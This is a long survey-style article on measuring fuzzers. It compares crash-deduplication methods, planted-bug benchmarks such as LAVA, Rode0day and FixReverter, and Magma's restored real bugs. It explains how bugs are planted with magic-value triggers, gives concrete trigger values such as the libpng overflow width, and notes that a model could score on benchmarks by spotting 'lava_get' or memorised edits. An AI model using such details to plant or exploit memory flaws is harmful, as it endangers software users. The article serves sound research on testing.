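With two frames, the fingerprint no longer includes the faulty function. If another function also corrupts a string and passes it to prepare, its crashes fall into the same group and the count misses a real bug.

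Three frames work here only because the faulty function happens to be three frames deep. The fuzzer CERT BFF hashes five frames, Honggfuzz seven, and a utility called afl-collect the whole stack, according to *Igor* (2021), by Jiang, Jiang and colleagues. The same crashing inputs can therefore produce three different counts.

For some bugs, no hash depth works. Jiang and colleagues describe a flaw in PHP that leaves a pointer with an invalid address. PHP then reads from that address in either the function get16u or get32u, depending on a format field in the file. The crashes differ in the last frame, so even a one-frame hash puts them in separate groups. Manès and colleagues note that after memory corruption, a program may not crash until some unrelated code asks for memory. By then the faulty function may have left the stack, so even a hash of the whole stack would miss it.

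### 57,142 "unique" crashes in cxxfilt

Klees and colleagues checked both methods against real fixes to cxxfilt, a binutils program they had used to compare AFL and AFLFast. The two fuzzers had produced 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL's rule classed as unique. Developers had fixed most of the bugs responsible over the following years. So the team built 812 versions of the program, one for each change to its source files, and ran every input on every version. When an input stopped crashing the program, they attributed it to the bug that the change had fixed.

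A code change can stop a crash without fixing the bug, for example by rearranging memory so that a stray read lands somewhere harmless. To avoid counting such changes as fixes, they compiled every version with sanitizers and treated any sanitizer report as a crash. They also read each change that had stopped a crash to see whether it fixed more than one bug. One change had imported a batch of work from another copy of the code, and they split it into five fixes.

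That left nine fixes, which accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs. Without the split there would have been five.

Klees and colleagues report 6,339 "unique" crashes per bug. This somewhat overstates AFL's error, because AFL applied its rule separately within each trial, while the total pools all the trials and so counts the same bug repeatedly. For a single trial they suggest around 500 crashes per bug, which is still far too many for crashes to be a useful measure of the number of bugs.

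Stack hashes of three frames did much better, with 595 hashes for the nine bugs, or about 66 each. But the results varied enormously from bug to bug, as four of the nine show:

| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes shared with other bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Stack hashing worked perfectly for bug H. Bug G was much harder to find. Only two inputs triggered it in all the trials, and both had hashes that other bugs also produced. Someone who kept one input per hash could have discarded both and missed bug G entirely. About 16% of all the hashes belonged to more than one bug. Stack hashing therefore inflated the total while hiding rare bugs, which a better fuzzer should be finding.

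Counting bugs also weakened the evidence that AFLFast is better than AFL. AFLFast found many more "unique" crashes than AFL, with a p-value of about 10^-10. It found only slightly more bugs per trial, with a p-value of 0.066, above the usual threshold. AFLFast may still be slightly better on cxxfilt. Every trial found bugs B, D and E, and none found more than five others, so the trials could differ by only a few bugs.

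Klees and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their ground truth. Sanitizers miss some errors, so a change that stopped a crash by accident may have been counted as a fix. Four inputs stopped crashing after changes that the team could not connect to any bug. Another reader might also have divided the changes differently. These problems could not explain the gap between nine and 57,000, but they could affect the p-value of 0.066. The experiment covers only one program, and they left open whether others would behave the same way.

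### Rough fixes

If a correct fix sorts crashes properly, a crude one might do nearly as well, because it only has to stop the right crashes, even if the program no longer works. Van Tonder and colleagues built a tool on this idea for two kinds of bug.

A null dereference happens when a program tries to use a pointer that points to nothing. For these crashes, the tool runs the program in a debugger, finds which variable was null, and inserts a check before the line that crashed to exit if that variable is null. For buffer overflows, it works backwards through the program's calls to C's copying functions, cutting each copy down to one byte until the crash stops. The tool took 18 seconds on average to write and check a patch.

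One of their bugs was in the database SQLite, which failed to stop after an error in part of a query and later used a null pointer. The developer's fix makes SQLite stop at the error. The automatic patch, in a different file, only checks the pointer much later, which prevents the resulting crashes without correcting the original mistake.

Van Tonder and colleagues tested 21 bugs in six projects. For 19 of them, grouping crashes by rough fix gave exactly the same result as grouping them by true fix. Across all 21, AFL reported 754 duplicates as separate bugs, BFF reported 41 and Honggfuzz reported 1,037. Grouping by rough fix reduced these counts to one, one and two.

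These results probably overstate how well the method works. Eighteen of the 21 bugs were null dereferences, which crash the program immediately and are fairly easy to patch. The team also produced the crashing inputs by mutating known crashing inputs, which they say probably yielded more duplicates than ordinary fuzzing would. Two bugs accounted for 915 of Honggfuzz's 1,037 duplicates, and both overwrote the stack that Honggfuzz was using to tell crashes apart.

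*FuzzerAid* (2022) also tests crashes against an altered program. It extracts the few statements needed to reproduce one crash and assigns any other input that crashes this reduced program to the same group.

A tool that relies on templates needs a new one for each kind of bug. In *PatchIsland* (2026), language-model agents write the patches instead. When a new crash arrives, the system first tries its existing patches, and if one stops the crash, it marks the crash as a duplicate. This automates the one-fix definition almost literally. It also brings back the problem of the program that exits at once, because a patch that disables too much code will stop crashes from other bugs too, and the system will mark them as duplicates that the agents never examine.

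### Tracing the cause

Other researchers have studied the program's execution in more detail instead of changing the program. *AURORA* (Blazytko, Schlögel and colleagues, 2020) starts from a single crashing input and looks for the cause of the crash. The tool mutates the input into many similar ones, only some of which crash the program, and records what the program does with each. It then generates around 1,000 simple conditions for every machine instruction, such as whether the program takes a branch or whether a stored value is suspiciously small. Its candidate explanations are the conditions that predict a crash best and earliest in the run.

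Blazytko and colleagues tested AURORA on 25 faults. In some of them, the program executed many millions of instructions between the mistake and the crash. One fault was in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. A script had redefined a type of error as a text string. When mruby later raised that error, it read the string's length, 32, as a memory address and crashed. The stack showed only error-handling code, and AddressSanitizer gave no further information, because the crash was the program's first illegal memory access. An expert needed several days to find the mistake, which AURORA located automatically.

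AURORA explains crashes but doesn't sort them, so someone would still have to decide whether two explanations describe the same bug. Jiang and colleagues built Igor to sort them. They reasoned that two crashes from one bug look different mainly because each input also runs a lot of irrelevant code. Igor therefore reverses the goal of ordinary fuzzing and mutates each crashing input for about 15 minutes to find versions that execute *less* code but still crash in the same place. It then turns each trimmed execution into a graph of which block of code led to which, and groups inputs with similar graphs.

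On ten programs with 39 bugs, Igor produced 48 groups, while Jiang and colleagues report that the older methods gave counts at least ten times too high. Igor still had trouble with rare bugs. When Jiang and colleagues gave it only three inputs for one bug in tiffcp, an image tool, Igor grouped them with inputs for a different bug. When they expanded the three inputs to 50, Igor separated the two bugs. The clustering step always returns at least two groups, so for a program with a single bug Igor has to use stack hashes instead.

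### Reading crash reports with a language model

The most thorough recent comparison is in *GPTrace*, by Herter, Ahlrichs and colleagues (2025). Their method needs only a crash's stack trace and AddressSanitizer report. A language model converts each of these texts into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then groups crashes with similar embeddings, without needing the number of groups in advance.

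They tested it on a version of the benchmark built for Igor, with more than 300,000 crashing inputs from 50 bugs in 14 programs. They compared it with Igor, with Crashwalk, which hashes the whole stack, and with DeFault, which groups crashes by the blocks of code most closely associated with crashing. DeFault's code isn't public, so they wrote their own version.

The F-measure in the table is 100 if every group contains one bug and every bug has one group. The last two columns show how many extra groups the average bug had and how many other bugs shared a group with it. The group totals are sums over the 14 programs.

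| Method | Groups (50 bugs) | F-measure | Surplus groups per bug | Other bugs mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTrace | 75 | 94 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Crashwalk | 1,213 | 76 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| DeFault | 28 | 82 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Igor | 40 | 72 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

A correct bug count doesn't guarantee correct groups. Igor has the total closest to 50 but the lowest F-measure. On the PDF tool pdftoppm, it formed three groups for three bugs, but it had split some bugs and merged others, and the errors cancelled out in the count.

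The F-measure can mislead too, because it weights each bug by its number of crashing inputs. Losing a bug like cxxfilt's bug G would barely lower the score. xmllint, a tool for checking XML files, had eight bugs, one of which produced about 79% of the inputs. DeFault put all the inputs into a single group and scored 75, while GPTrace formed 22 groups and scored 68. The last two columns weight every bug equally, and GPTrace does clearly best on them overall. Excluding xmllint, it formed 53 groups for 42 bugs, while Crashwalk formed 388.

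There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. Igor scored 98 on tiff2pdf in its own developers' tests but 56 in those of Herter and colleagues, which probably used a different sample of inputs. This suggests that the methods are sensitive to details of the set-up. These well-known projects were also probably in the embedding model's training data, and the model may do worse on unfamiliar code.

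GPTrace also deliberately chooses the grouping with the fewest groups when several look about equally good. Herter and colleagues reason that if it merges two bugs, the second will reappear once developers have fixed the first. That makes sense for a maintainer with a backlog, but in a test of fuzzers, usually nobody fixes the bugs and runs the fuzzer again, so the second bug is never counted.

*Stack Trace-Based Crash Deduplication with Transformer Adaptation* (2025) relies even more on text, fine-tuning a language model on stack traces alone. Its tool, dedupT, ranks the existing groups that a new crash report might belong to, and did this better than earlier methods. The ranking helps developers check for duplicates but doesn't by itself give a bug count.

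Simple fingerprints are still in use. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), which tests how well language models find bugs, identifies a crash by its type and up to three function names, after removing stack frames from the sanitizer and other supporting code. This signature is similar to the three-frame hash that gave 595 groups for cxxfilt's nine bugs. A crash counts only if the input produces the same signature in three separate executions. The benchmark's documentation notes that a defect reached by several call paths may count several times, and describes this as a tradeoff for a stable identifier. The inflation should be smaller than in fuzzing if models submit far fewer inputs, but a model that reached one bug by several call paths could still outscore a model that found two bugs.

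### One mistake or several?

Even when every fix is available, people can disagree about the number of bugs. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues note in *The Impact of Magma* (2026) that a single code change may fix several bugs, and that one bug may take several changes to fix if the first attempt missed some cases.

CVE numbers don't always correspond to distinct bugs either. Jiang and colleagues found one CVE for tiffcp that covered two separate mistakes. They also found two CVEs for the audio tool SoX that had different crash locations and call stacks, but a developer confirmed that both had the same cause.

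The hardest case for Jiang and colleagues was in the font library FreeType. Six functions with similar names each checked a different kind of table, and none made sure the table was long enough. A developer corrected five of them in one patch and the sixth ten days later. The first patch was incomplete, and a third patch, with its own CVE, completed the fix. The one-fix rule gives three bugs, and counting faulty functions gives six. Jiang and colleagues argue for one, because the same oversight caused all six faults.

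They reached that view after Igor had grouped the three CVEs together, which at first counted as an error. Their argument is reasonable, but checking the labels mainly where a tool disagrees with them tends to improve the tool's score. Settling such cases before running the tool would be safer.

Whether two crashes are the same bug sometimes depends on how a developer writes the fix. Van Tonder and colleagues describe a null pointer that a program might use on either of two branches. The crashes would count as one bug if the developer checked the pointer once before the branches divide, or as two if the developer checked it on each branch. Such choices matter a good deal when two fuzzers differ by a bug or two per trial, as AFL and AFLFast did on cxxfilt, but hardly matter when a method reports hundreds of crashes per bug.

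## Can planted bugs test a bug finder?

Klees and colleagues needed 812 builds of cxxfilt to trace its crashes to nine bugs, and even then they knew only about the bugs that AFL or AFLFast had found. A tester who plants the bugs has ground truth from the start.

With that knowledge, the tester can measure a tool's *miss rate*, the share of a program's bugs that it fails to find. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a security researcher who blogs as moyix, explained in *How to add a million bugs to a program* why this is otherwise hard. Anyone can measure false alarms by checking each bug that a tool reports, but a tool that reports 42 bugs could have found 99% of the total or 1%.

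Historical bugs are a partial solution, but they are scarce. In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) mention a set of just fourteen well-documented bugs that took about six months to assemble. They also warn that public collections quickly lose their value as tests, because developers tune their tools to the bugs in them. For example, according to Dolan-Gavitt's post, the toolmakers Coverity and GrammaTech improved their products to find Heartbleed soon after it became public, so it was no longer a fair test of whether those products could find an unknown bug.

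LAVA (Large-scale Automated Vulnerability Addition) is a tool that edits the source code of real C programs to add memory errors. Its developers set five requirements for the bugs in a useful collection:

- They should be cheap and plentiful, so that testers can discard one collection and make another.
- They should occur throughout a program's execution.
- The control and data flow around them should be typical of real programs.
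- Each should come with an input that triggers it, as proof that it exists.
- Very few inputs should trigger each bug, since otherwise anyone who ran the program would find it.

### How LAVA plants a bug

LAVA first runs the program on an ordinary input file and uses *dynamic taint analysis* to track which bytes of the file influence which variables. It looks for values that the file controls but the program barely uses, and scores them in two ways. *Liveness* is the number of branches that an input byte has helped to decide. The *taint compute number* is the depth of the calculation that produces a value from the input: 0 for a direct copy, 1 for the sum of two copies, and so on. A value that scores low on both is dead and uncomplicated. If it is also available at the right moment, LAVA can use it as a trigger.

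Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues illustrate this with a short function. It receives three integers, `a`, `b` and `n`, copied from the first twelve bytes of the input, and two memory addresses, `s` and `d`. The function adds `a` and `b` to get `c`, and returns immediately unless `a` equals a certain constant. It then runs a loop `n` times, adding to `c` each time. Finally, it calls `memcpy`, C's memory-copying function, to copy data from `s` to `d`. Just before that call, the scores are:

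| Value | Input bytes | Liveness | Taint compute number | Suitable trigger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `a` | 0–3 | 1 | 0 | No, it decides whether the function returns early |
| `b` | 4–7 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| `n` | 8–11 | n | 0 | No, it controls the loop |
| `c` | 0–7 | up to 1 | n + 1 | No, it is the result of a long calculation |

LAVA next finds an *attack point*, a later place in the program where an unexpected value could do damage. Here it is the `memcpy` call. LAVA replaces the destination `d` with `d+(b==0x6c617661)*b`. In C, a comparison equals 1 if true and 0 if false, so for almost every input the edit adds nothing to the address. But if `b` is `0x6c617661`, which spells "lava" in ASCII, the edit adds about 1.8 billion and the program writes far outside the intended memory. LAVA has already identified which four bytes of the file control `b`, so it can produce the triggering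 input by changing them.

If the trigger isn't in scope at the attack point, LAVA adds helper functions, `lava_set` and `lava_get`, to store and retrieve it. It then compiles the program and runs it on the altered file to check that it crashes.

Cruder edits are less reliable. When the team replaced a safer string-copying function in the command shell bash with a less safe one, bash crashed as soon as it started.

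### How many of the bugs worked?

Many attempts at planting a bug failed. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues used one input file for each of four programs and tested 2,000 randomly chosen candidates in each:

| Program | Lines of C | Candidate bugs | Working bugs out of 2,000 | Yield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| file | 10,809 | 17,518 | 774 | 38.7% |
| readelf | 21,052 | 276,367 | 1,064 | 53.2% |
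| bash | 98,871 | 447,645 | 192 | 9.6% |
| tshark | 2,186,252 | 1,240,777 | 354 | 17.7% |

At these rates, testing every candidate would have produced around 400,000 working bugs. The two scores helped predict success. Attempts succeeded 51.9% of the time when both were below 10, and never when the taint compute number was 10 or more.

The bugs were less varied than one would expect from their number. LAVA's developers count each pair of trigger and attack point as a separate bug, arguing that a tool has to analyze each one differently. All of readelf's candidate bugs were in two source files, and tshark's were in 122 of its 1,272 source files. LAVA can only plant bugs in code that the program runs on a given input file, and a large program runs little of its code on any one file.

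The edits also introduced some bugs by accident, such as using memory the program had already freed. The tools under test found some of these, so the team had to remove them and repeat the runs. Planted bugs still avoid most of the trouble with deduplication, because each has its own known trigger.

### The first scores

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested two unnamed tools, a coverage-guided fuzzer and a symbolic executor. Their first collection, LAVA-1, consisted of 69 copies of `file`, a program that identifies file types, with one bug in each. In 59 copies, the bug appeared when a four-byte value fell within a range whose width varied from copy to copy. Each tool had five hours to find each bug.

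| Values that trigger the bug | Chance that a random value works | Bugs | Found by fuzzer | Found by symbolic executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^28 | 1 in 16 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| 2^21 | 1 in 2,048 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 2^14 | 1 in 262,144 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^7 | 1 in 34 million | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 in 4.3 billion | 12 | 0 | 1 |

The fuzzer did well only when it was likely to hit a triggering value by chance. The width of the range made no clear difference to the symbolic executor, since a constraint solver can find one exact value as easily as any of several million. The executor had trouble getting deep enough into the program. Each of the other ten bugs was triggered only when two bytes matched a fixed value and two more were large enough. The fuzzer found two of these bugs and the symbolic executor found one.

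The second collection, LAVA-M, has many planted bugs in each of four small Unix utilities. Triggering any of these bugs required an exact four-byte value. In five hours per program, the fuzzer found 16 bugs and the symbolic executor found 27. They had two bugs in common, so together they found 41 of the 2,265 planted bugs.

The trade press reported the result under headlines such as New Electronics' *Researchers find as few as 2% of software bugs are detected*. But 2,136 of the bugs, or 94%, were in one program, `who`, which lists logged-in users and had room for so many because it reads a file full of fields it hardly uses. Only the symbolic executor found any of these, and the 18 it found all depended on one of two triggers. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129 bugs, or 18%. The 2% figure therefore mostly reflected how many bugs could be planted in `who`.

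### How fuzzers beat LAVA-M

A four-byte value has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. A fuzzer that guesses all four bytes at once, with no feedback, needs 4.3 billion tries on average to match a particular value. At 1,000 executions a second, that takes about 50 days. If the program instead compares the bytes one at a time, the fuzzer gets partial credit, as with "HI!". Each byte then takes 256 tries on average, and all four take about 1,000, or one second. (Both figures assume that the fuzzer is already changing the right part of the file.)

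The difference depends on how the compiler arranges the comparison, and a fuzzer's user can change that. A modified AFL called laf-intel splits large comparisons into smaller ones when it builds the program. A simpler method is to extract all the constants from the compiled program, since the magic value must be among them, and give them to the fuzzer as a *dictionary*, a list of byte sequences to try inserting. LAVA's developers anticipated part of this problem in 2016, noting that byte-by-byte checks would make the bugs easier for fuzzers and recommending a variety of triggers for any full-scale test.

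By early 2018, a new fuzzer called Angora had scored almost perfectly on LAVA-M, taking ten minutes on each of three programs and 45 minutes on `who`. In *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018), Dolan-Gavitt compared the published results with what older tools could do using these tricks. In one hour per program, standard AFL with a dictionary did at least as well as every published tool except Angora. With 24 hours and a few changed settings, AFL variants found at least 81% of the bugs in `who`.

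Dolan-Gavitt ran each fuzzer only once, so the exact scores are uncertain, but they differ from the original scores by far too much to be due to chance. He also found that his team had chosen a poor seed for md5sum, a program that checks files for changes. The seed made md5sum check twenty files on every run, and a seed listing one small file let AFL run more than ten times as fast. Some of the apparent progress since 2016 had therefore come from a weak baseline. He concluded that LAVA-M's "shelf life" was essentially over.

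LAVA was supposed to prevent this by letting testers replace a stale collection with a new one. They can still do so with the code in panda-re's *LAVA* repository, but a fuzzer that extracts the constants from each program can find the new magic values too. The tricks exploit LAVA's method of hiding bugs, so they work on any collection that uses the same method.

### What real bugs look like

Geng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities*, compared planted bugs with 80 real memory errors from 40 products. The planted bugs included those in the Cyber Grand Challenge programs, where security experts wrote both the programs and their bugs, and those in programs from Rode0day, a competition that grew out of LAVA.

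| Measure | LAVA-M | Rode0day | Cyber Grand Challenge | Real bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons with a 32-bit integer | 92% | 87% | 21.5% | 17% |
| Comparisons with a single character | 8% | 10% | 40% | 51% |
| Input altered before it reaches the comparison | 0% | 8% | 40% | 61.8% |
| Average code complexity | 8.6 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 8.1 |

The last row shows cyclomatic complexity, which rises with the number of decisions in the code. LAVA-M and Rode0day use realistic programs, but their bugs are less realistic than those in the Cyber Grand Challenge, whose programs are too simple.

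A LAVA-M bug also crashes the program as soon as the last comparison succeeds, while real bugs often need a further condition. In one example from Geng and colleagues, a program copies text into a 128-byte buffer, and an input that reaches the faulty line causes an overflow only if the text is too long for the buffer.

Some of these differences make planted bugs harder to find. When Geng and colleagues changed the comparisons in LAVA-M's base64 program to match the mix in real software, plain AFL found many more crashes, because single characters are easy to guess. When they instead made the program alter its input before each comparison, AFL found none. With both changes, it found fewer than with the first alone, but still significantly more than in the original. These totals count AFL's "unique" crashes, so they are unreliable as bug counts. Still, the experiment suggests that LAVA-M was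 too hard for a plain fuzzer and too easy for one with a dictionary, which would exaggerate the value of any technique for getting past magic values.

The Cyber Grand Challenge collection contains over 240 programs and five million lines of code, according to Frama-C's *Finding unexpected bugs in the DARPA CGC corpus* (2019), but much of the code is data tables and repeated copies of library functions. Frama-C, an analysis tool for C, also found faults in the programs that were not on the official list, so even when experts write a program to plant bugs in it, their list gives only the minimum number of bugs.

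### Fifty real bugs that no fuzzer found

Rode0day, a monthly contest that began in May 2018, addressed the problem of stale collections by using newly planted bugs. In its first year, the organisers planted thousands of bugs in more than 50 programs and evaluated 35 bug finders (Fasano, 2019, *Rode0day*).

Some versions of LAVA now also make the bugs harder, either by passing the trigger between functions in a more natural way or by combining three input values in an equation such as x × y − z = C, where C is a constant. A dictionary containing C seems less useful against these equations, because no single value has to equal C. But fuzzers got round this by setting x or y to 0 or 1, which simplifies the equation.

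The best evidence on whether planted bugs can replace real ones comes from *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021). Several of the researchers had helped build LAVA or run Rode0day, so they had no obvious motive to discredit planted bugs. They ran eight fuzzers on 16 Rode0day programs and the four LAVA-M programs, using 733,000 CPU hours.

In 24-hour runs, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. A paper that compared a new fuzzer with AFL could therefore have reported a large improvement or none, depending on whether AFL had a dictionary, which most fuzzing papers don't mention. QSYM, which combines mutation with symbolic execution, was the best tool overall and found the most bugs in ten of the 16 programs. The newer bugs were only moderately harder to find. The tools typically took about one minute to find the easier LAVA-M bugs,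 four minutes for the easier Rode0day bugs and three hours for the harder ones.

Three of the programs, SQLite, tcpdump and file, also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported. No fuzzer found any of them in any experiment.

Part of the explanation is that the test setup made many of the real bugs hard or impossible to detect. LAVA's bugs crash a program by themselves, so Bundt and colleagues had not used AddressSanitizer, but most of the real bugs are hard to detect without it. They had inputs that triggered 17 bugs in tcpdump, a network-monitoring tool, but all 17 needed different command-line options from the ones used in the contest, so no input file could have triggered them there.

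To measure how close fuzzers had got to the bugs, Bundt and colleagues defined a program's "main path" as the edges that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of 204 bugs planted in the three programs, 172 were on this path or one edge away from it. By contrast, 34% of the code blocks needed to trigger the known SQLite bugs were not reached by any fuzzer in any experiment. Two real bugs in `file` would have caused crashes even without AddressSanitizer, and both were at least two functions away from the main path.

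LAVA's bugs are easier to find than the real ones because LAVA plants them along the path of an ordinary input, and a fuzzer usually starts from an ordinary input. The real bugs also came from software that people had already tested heavily, so most of the easy ones were probably gone. Real bugs in a neglected program might be closer to LAVA's in difficulty.

Because every fuzzer scored zero on the real bugs, the experiment can't show whether the two kinds of bug would rank fuzzers differently. Geng and colleagues cite a comparison that gives a little evidence that they can. Angora found almost all the LAVA bugs and AFL did worse, but AFL did better than Angora on some real vulnerabilities. They name only three of these vulnerabilities, too few to show a general pattern.

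Bundt and colleagues suggest keeping planted bugs but placing them further from the main path, using conditions that dictionaries and split comparisons can't easily satisfy, and planting particular kinds of obstacle to find out where a fuzzer struggles. Planted bugs are well suited to that last purpose. For example, LAVA can show a tester whether a fuzzer can get past four-byte comparisons, even if the score doesn't predict how many real bugs the fuzzer would find.

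### Undoing real fixes

In *FixReverter*, Zhang, Patterson and colleagues (2022) tried to make planted bugs more realistic by basing them on fixes for real bugs. They studied fixes for 814 vulnerabilities and found three common patterns, which together covered 170 of them. In the most common pattern, a developer added a check that stops the function if a value is unsafe. In the other two, the developer tightened an existing condition or corrected a value before the program used it, as in a fix to the archive library libarchive that reduces any write size above the maximum.

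FixReverter searches a program for similar checks, analyses whether the value each one protects might reach an operation that could crash, and removes the checks where it might. This analysis ruled out 71% of the candidate sites. The resulting benchmark, RevBugBench, has 7,910 planted bugs in ten programs. The benchmark has no magic values to extract, and testers can add new programs because the tool is automatic.

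Five fuzzers, each run for three 24-hour trials on every program, together found 219 of the bugs. All five found 91 of these, and another 42 were found by only one, so the benchmark reveals differences between the fuzzers. AFL++ came first, closely followed by Eclipser, which had done especially well on LAVA-M.

RevBugBench lacks one of LAVA's main advantages, an input that triggers each bug. Some of its 7,910 bugs may be impossible to trigger, perhaps because another check catches the same bad value. The true miss rate is therefore unknown, and may be lower than the 97% calculated from the 219 finds. The benchmark can still be used to compare fuzzers.

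Planting so many bugs in one program also complicates the count. Beyond the 219, Zhang, Patterson and colleagues found 221 cases where the program crashed only when two or more planted bugs were present. To find the cause of a crash, they had to rerun its input with different combinations of bugs switched on. Magma, a benchmark that restores real historical bugs by hand, raises much less doubt about realism but has far fewer bugs.

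### Changing the code everywhere

*Mutation analysis*, a long-established way of evaluating software tests, makes every possible small change of certain kinds to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to" or deleting a function call, and measures how many of these changes the tests detect. It doesn't try to imitate particular bugs. The faults are of many kinds and in every part of the program, so developers can hardly tune a fuzzer to a magic value.

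The obstacle is computing time, since each change normally requires its own fuzzing run. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, reduced it in two ways. They first let each fuzzer explore the original program and checked which changes the resulting inputs already exposed. They then grouped the remaining changes so one run could test several that were unlikely to interfere with one another. Even so, evaluating one fuzzer on seven fuzz targets took 4.09 CPU years.

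The seven programs had 141,278 possible changes. A fuzzer got credit for a change if it found an input that made the altered program exit differently from the original.

| Fuzzer | Changes executed | Changes detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFL++ | 30.9% | 8.8% |
| Honggfuzz | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| AFL | 24.6% | 8.4% |
| libFuzzer | 25.9% | 7.5% |

So AFL++ missed over 91% of the changes, but this doesn't measure how often it misses vulnerabilities. Görz and colleagues examined 100 changes that were still undetected after another 24 hours of fuzzing. Eleven had no effect on the program's behaviour, 84 changed it in ways unlikely to cause a crash, and only five might have caused one. A fuzzer that watches for crashes had little chance of detecting the other 95, however good its inputs were. Turning on AddressSanitizer raised AFL++'s score only to 9.1%.

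For 71 of 100 recent vulnerabilities, a single change of these kinds could reintroduce the flaw, which is evidence that the changes are realistic. It doesn't follow that most such changes resemble vulnerabilities, and the 84 harmless-looking ones suggest otherwise. The method also found only small differences between the fuzzers. Of the changes that at least one fuzzer detected, all four detected 78.6%, and the top two fuzzers were 0.1 percentage points apart. Görz and colleagues conclude that better ways of recognising failures may now help more than further gains in coverage.

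### Bugs planted by language models

LAVA could plant only buffer overflows, and its developers doubted that their method would ever produce logic errors or cryptographic flaws. Language models don't have this restriction, because they can rewrite code in any way a programmer could. *CWE-bench* (2026) has 250 tasks in which an AI agent must find and repair vulnerabilities planted in real projects. The tasks cover 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages, and the agent gets no description of the flaw. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) uses a language model to choose weaknesses plausible in a given file and then rewrite the file to contain several at once.

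A model can also fail to plant a working bug, so planted bugs still need proof that they work. *CyberForge* (2026), which produces vulnerabilities for training AI agents, has language-model agents edit C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz and then checks the results automatically. Of 100 suitable projects, 80 yielded at least one vulnerability that passed the checks.

Planted bugs have another weakness when the bug finder can read source code. In 2016 Dolan-Gavitt pointed out that LAVA's bugs don't look like mistakes a programmer would make, so a human reviewer would very probably notice them. This hardly mattered for fuzzers, which run the program without judging whether its code looks natural. But a language model given the source could find most of LAVA-M's bugs by searching for `lava_get`, without understanding any of them.

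Bugs written by a model needn't have such an obvious label, but their style may still differ from the surrounding code. If the project is public, an agent may also have memorized the original version and be able to detect what changed. The bugs planted for DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge carry this risk too. Testers could check for both problems by having the same model make harmless edits elsewhere in the program. If an agent reports those edits as often as the planted vulnerabilities, it is only detecting that the code was changed.

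## Do restored real bugs make a better test?

The simplest way to test fuzzers on real bugs is to run them on an old version of a program, from before its developers fixed the bugs. Google's Fuzzer Test Suite, a forerunner of FuzzBench, did this with 24 programs. But any one version contains only the bugs that existed at the same time. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer pointed out in *Magma* (2020) that the suite had only 47 bugs, or about two per program. An old version also contains bugs that nobody has listed, so a crash may not come from a known bug.

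Magma instead puts old bugs back into the current version of each program, in which every known bug had been fixed. Its developers call this *forward-porting*. One program can then contain bugs from different years, and a small check for each bug records when an input triggers it. The first release had 118 bugs in seven open-source projects, including libpng, OpenSSL, PHP and SQLite. That is about 17 per project, far fewer than in LAVA-M, but they are real mistakes of 11 types.

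### One bug from fix to canary

CVE-2018-13785 was a flaw in libpng, a library for reading PNG images. To check whether part of a file is implausibly long, libpng estimates the size of one row of the image. For a simple colour image, it multiplies the width in pixels by three, for the three colour channels, and adds one. It then divides a large constant by the result.

The faulty code did this arithmetic in 32 bits, where the largest possible number is 4,294,967,295 and adding one to it gives zero. If the image is 1,431,655,765 pixels wide, three times the width is exactly this maximum, so the row size becomes zero and the program divides by it.

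Porting this bug into a newer libpng takes four steps:

1. Find the fix. The developers had changed one expression so that the program would use larger integers.
2. Reverse that change in the current version, which brings back the 32-bit arithmetic.
3. Write down the condition under which the fault occurs. Here, the row size equals zero.
4. Insert a *canary* just before the division. This is a line of code that records that the program got there, and whether the condition was true.

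Other bugs take more work to port. About a third of the fixes affected more than one function or block of code, and the person porting a bug often has to read the developers' discussion to find out what went wrong. Even so, HexHive, the Swiss research group that maintains Magma, reports that two undergraduates with no security experience added over 60 bugs in one semester, at less than 1.8 hours per bug. The group estimates that automating the process would take five to ten person-years, and someone would still have to check the results.

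The canary must not help the fuzzer. An ordinary "if" statement would add a branch to the program, and a coverage-guided fuzzer would count satisfying the condition as new coverage. So the canary executes the same instructions every time, adding one to a counter if the condition is met and zero if it isn't.

All canaries stop counting once an input has triggered its first bug, because the program may then behave in ways it otherwise never would. Hazimeh and colleagues give the example of a program that copies a text into a 16-byte buffer and then divides by the text's length. If the text has 16 characters, the zero byte that marks its end is written past the end of the buffer and changes the stored length to zero, so the division fails only because of the first bug.

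### Reached, triggered and detected

Magma distinguishes three stages. An input *reaches* a bug if it makes the program execute the canary. It *triggers* the bug if the canary's condition is also true at that point. The fuzzer *detects* the bug if it registers a failure, usually through a crash or a sanitizer report.

The libpng bug is very easy to reach, because the program runs the faulty calculation on ordinary images, but triggering it takes an image width of 1,431,655,765. If a fuzzer gets three of the width's four bytes right, the program behaves no differently than if it had got none right. Extracting constants from the program, the trick that beat LAVA-M, doesn't help either, because that number isn't in the code.

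The table shows average times for this bug in the original experiment, which ran for 24 hours. Trials that never triggered the bug count as 24 hours, so an average near 24 means most trials probably failed. The last column is for another libpng bug, which any image with a valid eXIf section (used for photo metadata) triggers.

| Fuzzer | Reached division bug | Triggered division bug | Triggered eXIf bug |
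| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SymCC-AFL | 15 seconds | 14.6 hours | 23 minutes |
| Honggfuzz | 10 seconds | 17.7 hours | 57 seconds |
| MOPT-AFL | 15 seconds | 22.6 hours | Never |
| AFL | 10 seconds | 22.6 hours | Never |
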